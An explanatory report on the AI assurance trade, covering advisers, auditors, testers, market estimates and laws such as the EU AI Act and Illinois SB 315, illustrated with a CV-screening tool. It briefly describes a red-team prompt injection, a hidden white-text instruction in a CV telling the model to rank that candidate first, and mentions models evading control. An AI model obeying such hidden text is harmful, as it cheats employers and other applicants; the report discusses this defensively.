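# The market for AI compliance, ethics consulting, auditing and testing

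## What is sold, who sells it and who buys it

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) can pay outside firms to advise them on law and ethics, certify their procedures, audit their systems and test their models. In Britain this trade is usually called AI assurance. In the strict sense, assurance is justified confidence in a claim about an AI system or company, given to people who cannot check the claim themselves, such as an employer choosing software or an applicant rejected by a program. Much of what the trade sells is advice that only the client reads, which is not assurance in this sense.

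Companies selling AI governance services appeared as early as 2010, and many more have opened in the past few years, according to the *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* from the IAPP, a professional association that began with privacy officers. These companies use older methods, which *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces to financial audits, workplace safety audits, and field experiments in which social scientists send employers matched job applications under different names. Financial auditing took its modern form after the British Parliament required company directors in 1844 to give investors audited accounts.

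### The services, seen from one buyer

A company might sell software for screening CVs. An employer uploads a job description and several hundred applications, and the software ranks them. The company designed the ranking, but a larger developer owns the language model that reads the CVs and rents the company access to it.

Early on, the managers might hire an ethics consultant to advise on values, harms and design choices, such as whether the tool should mark people down for career gaps, given who tends to have them. The consultant makes recommendations, which the company may ignore. A compliance adviser, often a law firm, finds out which rules apply where the customers are and writes a gap analysis, which compares each requirement with what the company does now and lists what is missing. Much of what is missing is usually paperwork. Governance software stores this paperwork, with an inventory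 of models, a file of risk assessments and approvals, and a dashboard that shows which of them are out of date.

Before launch, the company needs to know how the tool behaves. A testing firm can run it on thousands of CVs, measure how often its ranking agrees with that of experienced recruiters, and compare the rates at which it shortlists men and women. The same firm may offer red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. They might hide an instruction to the language model, in white text on a white page, to put this candidate first. The company gets the results of both kinds of test and has to decide for itself whether they are good enough.

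Then a large employer asks for proof. An auditor can examine the tool against stated criteria and issue an opinion. A certification body can certify that the company's procedures meet a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An insurer can sell cover for some of the cost if a rejected applicant sues. The company could also pay someone to keep testing the tool in use, since both the applicants and the rented model change. In *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, Pratt reports from a 2026 summit in Glasgow that monitoring after deployment is the service clients request least.

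The IAPP sorts vendors into four categories, and most of these purchases fit them. Gap analyses and governance software fall under "policy and compliance", testing under "technical assessments and evaluations", audits and certificates under "assurance and auditing", and ethics consulting under "consulting and advisory". The scheme leaves out insurance. It also leaves out many smaller testing firms, because it covers only vendors with a comprehensive offer rather than a single tool. The IAPP warns that many vendors work in several categories at once. An auditor, for example, becomes an adviser as well if it sells a remedy for a weakness it finds in a client's system. Many providers that find such weaknesses do go on to sell a remedy, according to interviews reported in *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024) by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of British regulators.

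### Audit, evaluation and the three parties

An audit examines a system or organisation against stated criteria and ends in a conclusion that others may rely on. The criteria may come from a written standard, a law or a company's own claims. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and it may or may not form part of an audit. For example, a tester who finds that a CV-screening tool shortlists 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women has carried out an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when someone compares the two rates with a threshold fixed beforehand and signs a conclusion.

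People in the trade also classify the work by who does it. In first-party work, the company examines its own system. Second-party work is done by somebody with a business interest in the result, such as an employer that is about to buy the tool. Third-party work is done by an outside organisation with no stake in the outcome apart from any fee. Because the audited company, or auditee, usually chooses and pays the outsider, some authors call a hired auditor "second-party" and keep "third-party" for researchers and journalists who investigate uninvited. Accountants and certifiers count a paid outsider as a third party.

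Usage beyond this is unsettled. The DRCF treats "assurance", "auditing" and "assessment" as near synonyms, and the providers it interviewed said there is no agreed definition. American guidance tends to use the term "AI risk management". *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found that managers in recruitment were more familiar with the phrase "ethical AI", while those in finance talked about risk and governance.

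"Audit" is the most ambiguous term. Mökander separates technology-oriented audits, which examine a system's outputs for different inputs, from process-oriented audits, which examine how its maker manages quality. Social scientists also use "audit study" for a kind of experiment. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with similar invented résumés, and those with white-sounding names were 50 per cent more likely to get a call back. Researchers of this kind often want to expose an injustice, whereas a professional auditor's work serves to "produce comfort", a phrase Mökander takes from the accounting scholar Michael Power. So when the CV company advertises its tool as audited, a customer has to ask whether that means an experiment with invented applicants, a week spent reading policy documents, or a set of accuracy tests.

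### The sellers

Accounting firms have the widest reach. According to Mökander, firms that grew up on financial audits have used their know-how and market position to sell AI audits too. The largest accounting firms are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. In *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), the English accounting institute ICAEW saw "a considerable opportunity" for its members. The same article quotes Tim Gordon of the consultancy Best Practice AI, who thought more assurers were probably still trying to work out what they should be doing than were doing it.

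Certification bodies come from product safety and quality management. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes a service sold by the British Standards Institution (BSI) that checks an AI system's algorithms, models and datasets and measures bias according to an international standard. UL Solutions, an American company known for testing electrical goods, also has an interest in the field. Its staff contributed to Brundage (2026), a paper on AI auditing, as did people from the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance.

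Other sellers include specialist audit firms, such as BABL AI and ORCAA in the United States, and security testers, such as HackerOne and Gray Swan, which apply hacking methods to language models. Our CV company would have to choose between large and small providers. Large providers told the DRCF's interviewers that they offer full technical audits with tailored recommendations, while small ones more often review governance from a distance. But the interviews suggested that large providers may lack expertise in narrow fields, and one of the two examples given was software that automates recruitment.

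Other organisations test the most capable general-purpose models, including the kind that the CV company rents. One is METR, a Californian non-profit. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) names the firms Apollo Research and Faculty AI as part of a cluster around the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute is a government body and sells nothing. It examines new models that developers agree to share, and gives its testing software away.

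Finally, AI developers sell assurance themselves. They are the largest group of suppliers in Britain, which DSIT attributes to their access to the inner workings of the models. Outsiders often lack this access. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit motive.

### How large the market is

DSIT's 2024 report contains the best official count of UK firms that supply AI assurance, and people were still using it in 2026. The consultancy Frontier Economics, which did the analysis, estimated that there were 524 firms: 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms, 84 specialists and 33 companies that mainly use AI in-house. They employed about 12,572 people. The count excludes non-profits and universities.

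The 524 firms generated £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is the value of what they sell minus the cost of what they buy in. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* presents this figure as a contribution to the economy. Some later accounts, including ICAEW's, call it revenue, but the firms' revenue would be higher. In British cyber security, a much larger sector with 2,603 firms, revenue is £14.7 billion and gross value added is about £9.1 billion, according to the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026).

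The independent part of the market is smaller still, with the 84 specialists accounting for £0.36 billion. Specialists and AI developers together employ 96 per cent of the workforce, which leaves about 500 people for the other 215 firms, or an average of two to three each. If that is right, the accountants and other diversified firms had barely begun this work in 2024. The low figure may also mean that the study's method undercounts staff who do this work among other duties. Other figures in the study also suggest thin data. It puts the share of suppliers in London at somewhere between 47 and 69 per cent. The UK government's roadmap cites the same research for a count of 161 "UK-based" firms, presumably because the larger total includes suppliers with headquarters abroad. An earlier official study found only 17 specialists. DSIT interprets the rise to 84 as growth, but some of it could come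 from a more thorough search.

Frontier Economics expects the British market to reach £6.53 billion of gross value added by 2035 if it keeps growing as it did over the previous five years, at 18 to 19 per cent a year. The government's roadmap gives £18.8 billion for the same year if barriers to AI adoption fall, which would require growth of about 30 per cent a year for eleven years. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite the roadmap for a figure of nearly £20 billion, but give the year as 2030 instead of 2035.

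Commercial and think-tank projections of the global market differ by a factor of nearly forty and are weak evidence of what buyers will spend. Grand View Research's *AI Trust, Risk And Security Management Market Size* (2025) forecasts $7.44 billion by 2030. Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* forecasts $15.8 billion. The Social Market Foundation's *AI assurance market could generate over £18bn a year* gives a figure of $276 billion. The projections differ partly because they measure different things. Forrester counts only off-the-shelf governance software, while Grand View counts a bundle that includes tools for explaining and operating models. The Social Market Foundation's figure covers everything concerned with the safety, security and reliability of AI products. The publishers also have reasons to prefer a big number. Grand View sells its report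 for $4,950 a copy, and the Social Market Foundation was arguing for government support of the industry. Mökander cites an estimate of just over $110 billion for all financial auditing and accounting in 2017. The highest AI assurance forecast for 2030 is two and a half times that.

### Why firms buy, and why demand stays low

Demand is strongest in industries that were already used to inspection before AI. DSIT found that the specialists' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. Providers told the DRCF that most clients come to protect their reputation, though laws abroad had begun to matter more, particularly the European Union's AI Act and New York's law on bias in automated hiring, which both cover CV-screening software.

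Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil-society groups, published *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* in March 2026. The paper names regulation, liability and market expectations as the drivers of demand. For the CV company, market expectations would mean an employer's purchasing department that refuses to sign without an audit. Insurers also exert some pressure, and the law firm ZwillGen reports that those selling cyber and technology cover increasingly ask about pre-launch testing. But Gordon observed in 2025 that a company without AI assurance could still get insured, and Partnership on AI doubts that insurance will increase demand much soon, because insurers first need a more developed assurance industry. Even then, they would deal mainly with legal liability, which covers only some of the harm an AI system can do.

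Pratt, who works at Partnership on AI, gives four reasons from its study why so few firms hire an independent assessor: regulators have not made clear what they expect, and companies know little about what independent assurance offers, worry about exposing proprietary systems, and know little about the risks of new systems. *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, from Resaro, a company that sells AI testing, also cites low awareness of risks and adds that regulation is fragmented.

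DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders partly supports the point about ignorance. Only 44 per cent felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI complied with existing British rules, and 35 per cent were familiar with red teaming. Yet 94 per cent knew of compliance audits and 62 per cent knew of bias audits. Managers at our CV company have probably heard of the service they most need, so something else must be holding them back.

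Frontier Economics gives economic reasons that would apply even to a well-informed buyer. One is unequal information. The company cannot easily tell a careful audit from a careless one, so a careful auditor struggles to charge more. This is plausible, since DSIT found no system in Britain for checking the quality of assurance tools and services. Another reason is that audits benefit people who do not pay for them. Applicants gain if an audit removes a bias from the CV tool, but the company pays for the audit, and a rival that skips it can charge less. The other reasons are uncertainty about where the AI market is heading and the difficulty of getting many firms to act together.

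If spillovers are a large part of the problem, explaining the merits of audits to managers will not solve it. Somebody has to require audits or make it expensive to go without them. People in the field mostly lean towards this view. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports that people interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said firms had too little incentive to adopt assurance without regulation and liability. Legislation was the most popular remedy at the Glasgow workshop, chosen by 46 per cent of 76 respondents, followed by public registers and incident reporting at 41 per cent. Many participants presumably stood to gain from a mandate. Legislators have also taken up the idea, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal legislation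 in the United States, executive actions and proposals from the industry.

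## When the law requires an outside assessment

Whether a company may assess its own AI system or must use an outside assessor depends on where it sells and what the system does. The European Union (EU) treats hiring software, such as the CV-screening company's, as high-risk but lets the maker assess it. In New York City, an employer may not use the tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers, which may include the one that supplies the company's language model. The requirement won't apply to the CV company itself, because it trains nothing on that scale.

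For online platforms and AI developers, whether the law requires an outside assessment depends more on size than on purpose. Legislators measure size by users, revenue or the computation used to train a model. The table lists the main rules. A "notified body" is a certifier, usually a private firm, that a European government has designated to check products.

| Rule | Who is covered | Self or outside assessment | Criteria | Publication | In force |
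|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: hiring, credit, education and four other areas | Makers of high-risk systems | Self | The Act's requirements; European standards to follow | Maker's declaration in an EU database, partly closed to the public | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: biometrics | Makers of high-risk systems | Self if the maker fully applies European standards, otherwise a notified body | Same | Same, with any certificate | 2 December 2027 |
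| EU AI Act: AI in regulated products | Manufacturers | Whichever the product's own law prescribes | The Act's requirements and the product's own law | Varies by product | 2 August 2028 |
| EU general-purpose AI code | Developers that sign and have models with "systemic risk" | Both, with two exceptions | Risk limits that the developer sets | Report to the EU's AI Office; public summary where needed | Underlying duties since 2 August 2025 |
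| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Platforms and search engines with 45 million or more monthly EU users | Outside, yearly | The Act's duties and any codes the platform has joined | Report with redactions | Since August 2023 for the first platforms |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Outside, yearly | Disclosure duties and the developer's own safety framework | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
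| White House accord | Six companies | Both | Left for the companies to develop | Reports go to a board committee | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary |

### The AI Act's two routes

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern high-risk systems. Many of these systems are used in eight sensitive areas: biometrics (such as face recognition), critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products also counts as high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, the maker has to show that the system meets requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. This procedure, called conformity assessment, has two routes.

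Under the route called internal control, the company does all the checking. It confirms that its quality management system meets the Act, examines the technical documentation to see whether the AI system does too, and checks that how it built the system and how it plans to monitor it after sale match the documentation. The company then signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system. No outsider has to review the system before launch, although national authorities can later demand the documentation, fine the company or order it to withdraw the system.

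On the other route, a notified body reads the same documentation and assesses the same quality management system. It can inspect the training and test data, ask for more tests, or run its own if it finds the company's tests inadequate. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate and then periodically audits the quality management system.

Companies in seven of the eight areas, including employment, use internal control, so the CV company can assess itself. A company may need a notified body only in biometrics. Even there, it can choose internal control if it has fully applied either the European technical standards that cover the Act's requirements or the substitute specifications that the European Commission can issue. It must use a notified body if it has followed only part of the standards or if no standards exist.

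According to the Act's preamble, legislators restricted outside assessment at first because certifiers' experience was in product safety, and software that ranks applicants or borrowers poses a different kind of risk. The Commission may move other areas to the notified-body route later. The European Union's 2026 amendments include a list of codes for the systems that each notified body is competent to assess. For now, the list has subject codes for regulated products and biometrics but none for hiring or credit.

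The company also decides first whether its system is high-risk. Systems in the eight areas are exempt if they perform only a narrow or preparatory task, such as converting CVs to a common format. A company that claims this exemption must record its reasons. Our CV company could not claim it because its tool profiles people, and a system in one of these areas that does so always counts as high-risk.

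When AI is part of a product, the law covering that product determines how it is assessed. Software that reads X-rays, for example, generally needs assessment by a notified body under the EU's rules on medical devices, and that body will check the AI Act's requirements at the same time. The 2026 amendments made clear that a product does not need an outside assessment merely because it contains high-risk AI. Some product laws let manufacturers skip outside assessment if they follow European standards. Manufacturers of products with high-risk AI may still do this, but only if they also apply standards or specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

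A separate arrangement applies to high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and to those built into the largest platforms. The Commission's AI Office supervises most of these. If one needs an outside assessment, the Commission entrusts it to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf, and the company pays that body directly. Under the other rules in the table, the assessed company normally chooses the assessor as well as paying it. This exception will cover few systems, mostly in biometrics, because AI in regulated products mostly falls outside it and the other seven high-risk areas don't require an outside assessment.

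### Later dates, and more work for advisers

The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for products. The amendments that postponed them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) links the delay to the technical standards, which the EU's standards committee now has time to publish. Once the EU lists them in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following them complies with the duties they cover. A certificate for the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 does not by itself create that presumption.

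Systems put on the market before the relevant date are also exempt until the company significantly changes their design. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The CV company therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and to redesign as little as possible afterwards.

Most of the demand the AI Act creates for outside firms will probably be for advice rather than audits. A company that will sign its own declaration needs somebody to explain the requirements and help with the file. It may also hire an auditor, perhaps because a customer insists, but the law does not require it to. The CV company also needs information about the rented language model that only the model's developer can provide. Under the amended Act, the two companies must agree in writing on what information and technical access the developer will supply.

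### Outside evaluators in the general-purpose AI code

The developer of that language model also has duties. The heaviest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must evaluate such models and reduce the risks, but they may do the testing themselves.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own testers, and to give these evaluators enough access, information and time.

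The code lets a developer do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full assessment. The second is when it looked for evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain the omission in its report to the AI Office.

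Developers can easily meet the exception for failing to find a qualified evaluator while the market is young. An evaluator needs expertise in the particular risk, such as biological weapons, experience of testing models, and secure ways of handling confidential information. Few organisations have all three, and the developer judges which ones do, subject to the AI Office's review of its explanation.

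Even when outsiders test a model, they are evaluating it rather than auditing it, because the developer sets the level of risk it will accept. An evaluator can report that the model gives useful help with a dangerous laboratory procedure, but the developer decides whether that exceeds the accepted level.

### Audits of the largest platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines, including YouTube, TikTok and Facebook, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audits cover AI because these companies must assess and reduce the risks from the algorithms that recommend posts and select advertisements.

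The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit starts, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it ends. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or take a fee that depends on the result. These rules restrict self-review, where a firm audits work it helped to design, but the platform still picks the auditor.

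That choice worried two research groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, while the Commission was drafting detailed rules for the audits. Their joint statement, *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*, predicted that the work would favour the four big accounting firms, which might please their clients to keep lucrative contracts. The groups called this "audit capture". They also wanted stronger oversight of what platforms black out in the published reports, and access to the full versions for vetted researchers. Both groups had an interest in the matter, since they investigate platforms uninvited and were asking for money for non-profits that do this.

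The platforms published the first reports in late 2024, and the big accounting firms had done much of the work. For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a negative opinion can result from one negative conclusion or several. Auditors in the first round found platforms complying with many duties and breaching others.

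Paying the auditor therefore did not guarantee a clean report, which counts against the crudest version of the capture argument. It is weaker evidence against a subtler version, because a client's displeasure could more easily influence findings that require a lot of judgement. An auditor needs little judgement to report that a platform's public archive of advertisements lacks a required entry, but a great deal to decide whether its measures against, say, harm to teenagers are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", as the DSA requires.

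### Illinois SB 315

Illinois was the first US state to require yearly outside audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. California and New York had already passed safety laws for such developers. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had pushed for stronger oversight in those states too, but neither final law included it. The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026.

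Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer". Such a company has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, and it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

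#### What the auditor examines

Such a developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later. The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which requires the developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework describes how the developer sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of using them internally. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

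The ban on misleading statements could be the most useful part for an auditor. If a developer announces that a model gives no real help with biological weapons, the auditor can compare that claim with the internal test results. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in a different section, so the audit does not have to cover it.

The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists everyone who worked on the audit, the methods they used, the kinds of information they reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

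#### Who qualifies, and what they may see

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. It must also work consistently with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The Illinois General Assembly did not require auditors to be licensed or accredited. The auditor and the company it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

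These independence rules are looser than the DSA's. Illinois set no limit on how many years one firm can audit the same developer. It also did not expressly bar the auditor from selling advice to the developer, though the Act's undefined term "financial interest" might cover a consulting contract. An auditor that had helped write a developer's safety framework would have to disclose the conflict but could perhaps still audit compliance with the framework.

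The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require auditors to read these on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. "Materials" plainly covers documents, but it is less clear whether the term also entitles an auditor to run tests on the model.

#### Publication, retention and penalties

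Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It can redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. It must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years. State officials can ask for the report, but the same redactions apply, so they may never see all of it. But the Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to receive some.

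Only the attorney general can sue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. A developer can be penalised for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework, so an unfavourable report could become evidence against it. The penalties do not cover poor work by the auditor.

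A developer could one day meet Illinois's requirements by complying with federal rules instead, if the state finds that those rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. The federal audits would also have to cover incident reporting, which the Illinois audit is not required to cover.

#### Does the profession exist?

In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column in an American trade publication for accountants, Bramwell (2026) objects that the statute orders an audit but "describes a profession that does not exist".

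This is partly right. Accountants already know how to examine internal controls and sign an opinion, and organisations such as METR know how to test frontier models. The Act lets an audit firm hire or contract the technical experts it lacks, and the audit is mainly about whether a company did what it promised, which is familiar work for accountants. But no licence yet exists to show that an auditor is competent to do this work, and the reference to "generally accepted" standards is premature because there is no settled set of standards for auditing frontier AI safety.

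According to MultiState, the 2028 start leaves roughly a year and a half to build up the expertise. That is probably too little time to settle the science, though it is enough to recruit people. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that it is still notoriously hard to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that people agree little about which risks matter most. Other states have begun to address who may call themselves an auditor. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of licensing, and California's SB 813 and AB 1405 provide for standards and a register, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

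### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which makes the chips that most of the others depend on. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for frontier models:

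1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover biological, chemical and cyber risks, and models that get into other people's computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
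4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and sees that the company deals with the findings.

The accord creates no legal duty, so it could not serve as the federal equivalent that would free a developer from the Illinois audit. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord leaves open the possibility of later legislation and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that it was only "a start".

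Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the third layer has a gap because the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep the promise by hiring a firm to look at a narrow set of controls that the same firm had helped to design. A customer could not easily distinguish that developer from one that had commissioned a thorough inspection from a firm with no ties to it.

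Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, and she recommends minimum qualifications, independent quality checks and, where appropriate, accreditation. Such rules would favour firms like hers over newer rivals. Her criticism of the accord is still valid, but it applies less to Illinois, where the law at least bans financial interests and fees that depend on the result.

### Which rules give an auditor something to apply

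It is easier for a law to require an audit than to specify what the auditor should measure. The AI Act has the most detailed criteria of the rules in the table, and the coming standards should make them more precise, but in seven of its eight areas companies assess themselves. New York City's hiring law is narrower but prescribes a calculation, so two competent auditors with the same data should get the same figures. The DSA includes some duties that an auditor can check as matters of fact and others that require a judgment about what is reasonable.

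Illinois law requires an audit and sets disclosure duties that are specific enough to check, but the audit centres on a framework the developer writes itself. One developer might promise not to release any model that scores above a stated level on a test of virology skills, while another promises to "consider appropriate safeguards". The second promise is much harder to break, which gives developers a reason to promise little. A clean audit of the second developer would therefore reveal less about its safety than a report of minor lapses at the first.

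Publication provides some protection, because anyone can read the two frameworks and see which is vaguer. The accord lacks even this protection, at least until its signatories agree on standards, which they have said they will meet to develop. The choice probably reflects how little is settled about frontier models. Legislators can write a formula for comparing shortlisting rates, but there is no agreed measure of how close a model is to helping someone cause a catastrophe. The Illinois Act leaves room for such standards, because each framework has to describe how the developer approaches incorporating national and international ones. If good standards appear and developers adopt them, auditors could apply them without any change to the law.

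## Buying advice from ethics consultants and compliance advisers

Companies that assess their own AI systems, as the AI Act lets most makers of high-risk systems do, still have to find out what the rules require and whether their products comply. Many hire a compliance adviser, an ethics consultant, or one firm to do both jobs.

Advisers work in private, so outsiders know little about what they do. One of the better sources is *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024), an interview study of 34 people who review companies' AI. The researchers call them auditors, but much of what they sold was advice. Engagements lasted from a few weeks to more than a year, and advisers and clients often renegotiated the scope along the way.

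### An engagement step by step

The adviser starts by listing the client's AI systems. For the CV-screening company, the list might include the ranking software, the rented language model, a chatbot on the website and a note-taking tool that the sales team signed up for without telling anyone. The client receives a register with each system's purpose, owner, supplier and data. Any system missing from the register will also be left out of every later step. Schiff and colleagues found that many clients could not say where their data was or which models used it, and that practitioners spent much of their time persuading clients to keep basic records.

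Next, the adviser sorts the systems by legal risk. In the EU, the ranking software is high-risk, the chatbot has to tell visitors that they are talking to a machine, and almost no duties would apply to a spam filter. The client receives a memo that gives each system a category, with reasons and deadlines. The adviser may be tempted to assign a low category to please the client, or to find extra duties to sell more work. Sometimes the law is unclear. One interviewee said that the honest answer to a client's question was "I don't know, regulators don't know."

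The gap analysis then covers one rule or standard at a time. Schiff and colleagues saw practitioners converging on the EU AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines from the American standards agency NIST. The client receives a long table listing the evidence for each requirement and who should fill each gap. The usual mistake is to count a requirement as met because a document exists. For example, the company's policy might promise that a recruiter reviews every rejection, while recruiters actually approve hundreds a day without reading them.

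In an impact assessment, the adviser asks whom the system could harm and how badly, and ideally puts these questions to job applicants as well as engineers. The client gets a list of possible harms, ranked by severity and likelihood. Such conversations can bring up problems nobody had thought to test for. ORCAA, the American audit firm, interviewed outsiders when it reviewed the hiring-software company HireVue. According to VentureBeat, one of them worried that HireVue's analysis of faces in video interviews would work differently for people with head coverings and send more of their applications to human review. But few practitioners in the interview study sought out members of the public, and they mostly talked to data scientists and other technical staff.

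An adviser's report might recommend dropping a data field, adding a human check or staying out of some markets. When a fairer model would be less accurate, the client decides how much accuracy to give up. A weak report identifies problems without explaining how to fix them. *Ethics as a service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021) finds the same fault in many published ethics tools, which can show that a dataset is biased but give little help in correcting it. Reports can also be wrong. In October 2025, invented quotations and citations came to light in a review that Deloitte Australia had prepared for a government department with the help of generative AI. Deloitte gave a partial refund, according to Kingsley Napley's *When AI gets it wrong* (2025).

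After that, the adviser drafts policies and trains staff. The client might receive a procedure for approving new systems, terms of reference for an ethics committee and a short course. ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria and licenses firms to use them, sets a minimum for such training. Companies seeking certification under its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) must give their AI teams and senior managers at least two to three hours a year, including on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Two hours is enough to explain this bias to recruiters, but probably not enough to change how they screen hundreds of CVs under a deadline.

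Some months later, the adviser should come back, ask which recommendations the company has followed, and test the system again. The client gets a progress report, or a dashboard that alerts it when the results drift. Practitioners in the interview study said that companies increasingly wanted to track their models after launch, but that it was hard to decide how much drift should trigger an alert. Repeating a review can also be difficult. One interviewee said that several systems she had reviewed no longer existed, and that she could not simply reuse the previous year's metrics on the others.

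### Adviser and auditor compared

An auditor may read many of the same documents and run many of the same tests as a consultant or adviser. They differ mainly in their duties and in whom they owe them to.

| | Adviser | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the work serves | The client | People who rely on the conclusion, though the auditee usually pays |
| Who sets the question | The client, who may change it as the work goes on | A law, a standard or the contract, before the work starts |
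| Criteria | Anything useful, including the client's own values | Written and fixed beforehand |
| Evidence | Whatever the client shares; a rough test may do | Enough to support the conclusion, with records that another auditor could check |
| Product | Recommendations, draft policies, training | A conclusion on each criterion |
| Who may read it | The client; legal privilege may protect a lawyer's advice | The auditee and the intended users, sometimes the public |
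| Liability | Mainly to the client, under the contract | To the auditee and, in some places, to others who relied on the conclusion |
| Freedom to publish | Almost none without the client's consent | Whatever the law or contract allows |

Suppose the CV-screening tool shortlists 30 per cent of applicants under 40 but only 18 per cent of equally qualified older ones. An adviser who notices this might trace it to the extra points the software gives for recent degrees. She writes a confidential memo that recommends removing graduation dates and testing again. The managers can accept the advice, ask for a cheaper fix or do nothing. If they accept it before launch, the flaw will not affect any applicants, and nobody outside the company will know it existed.

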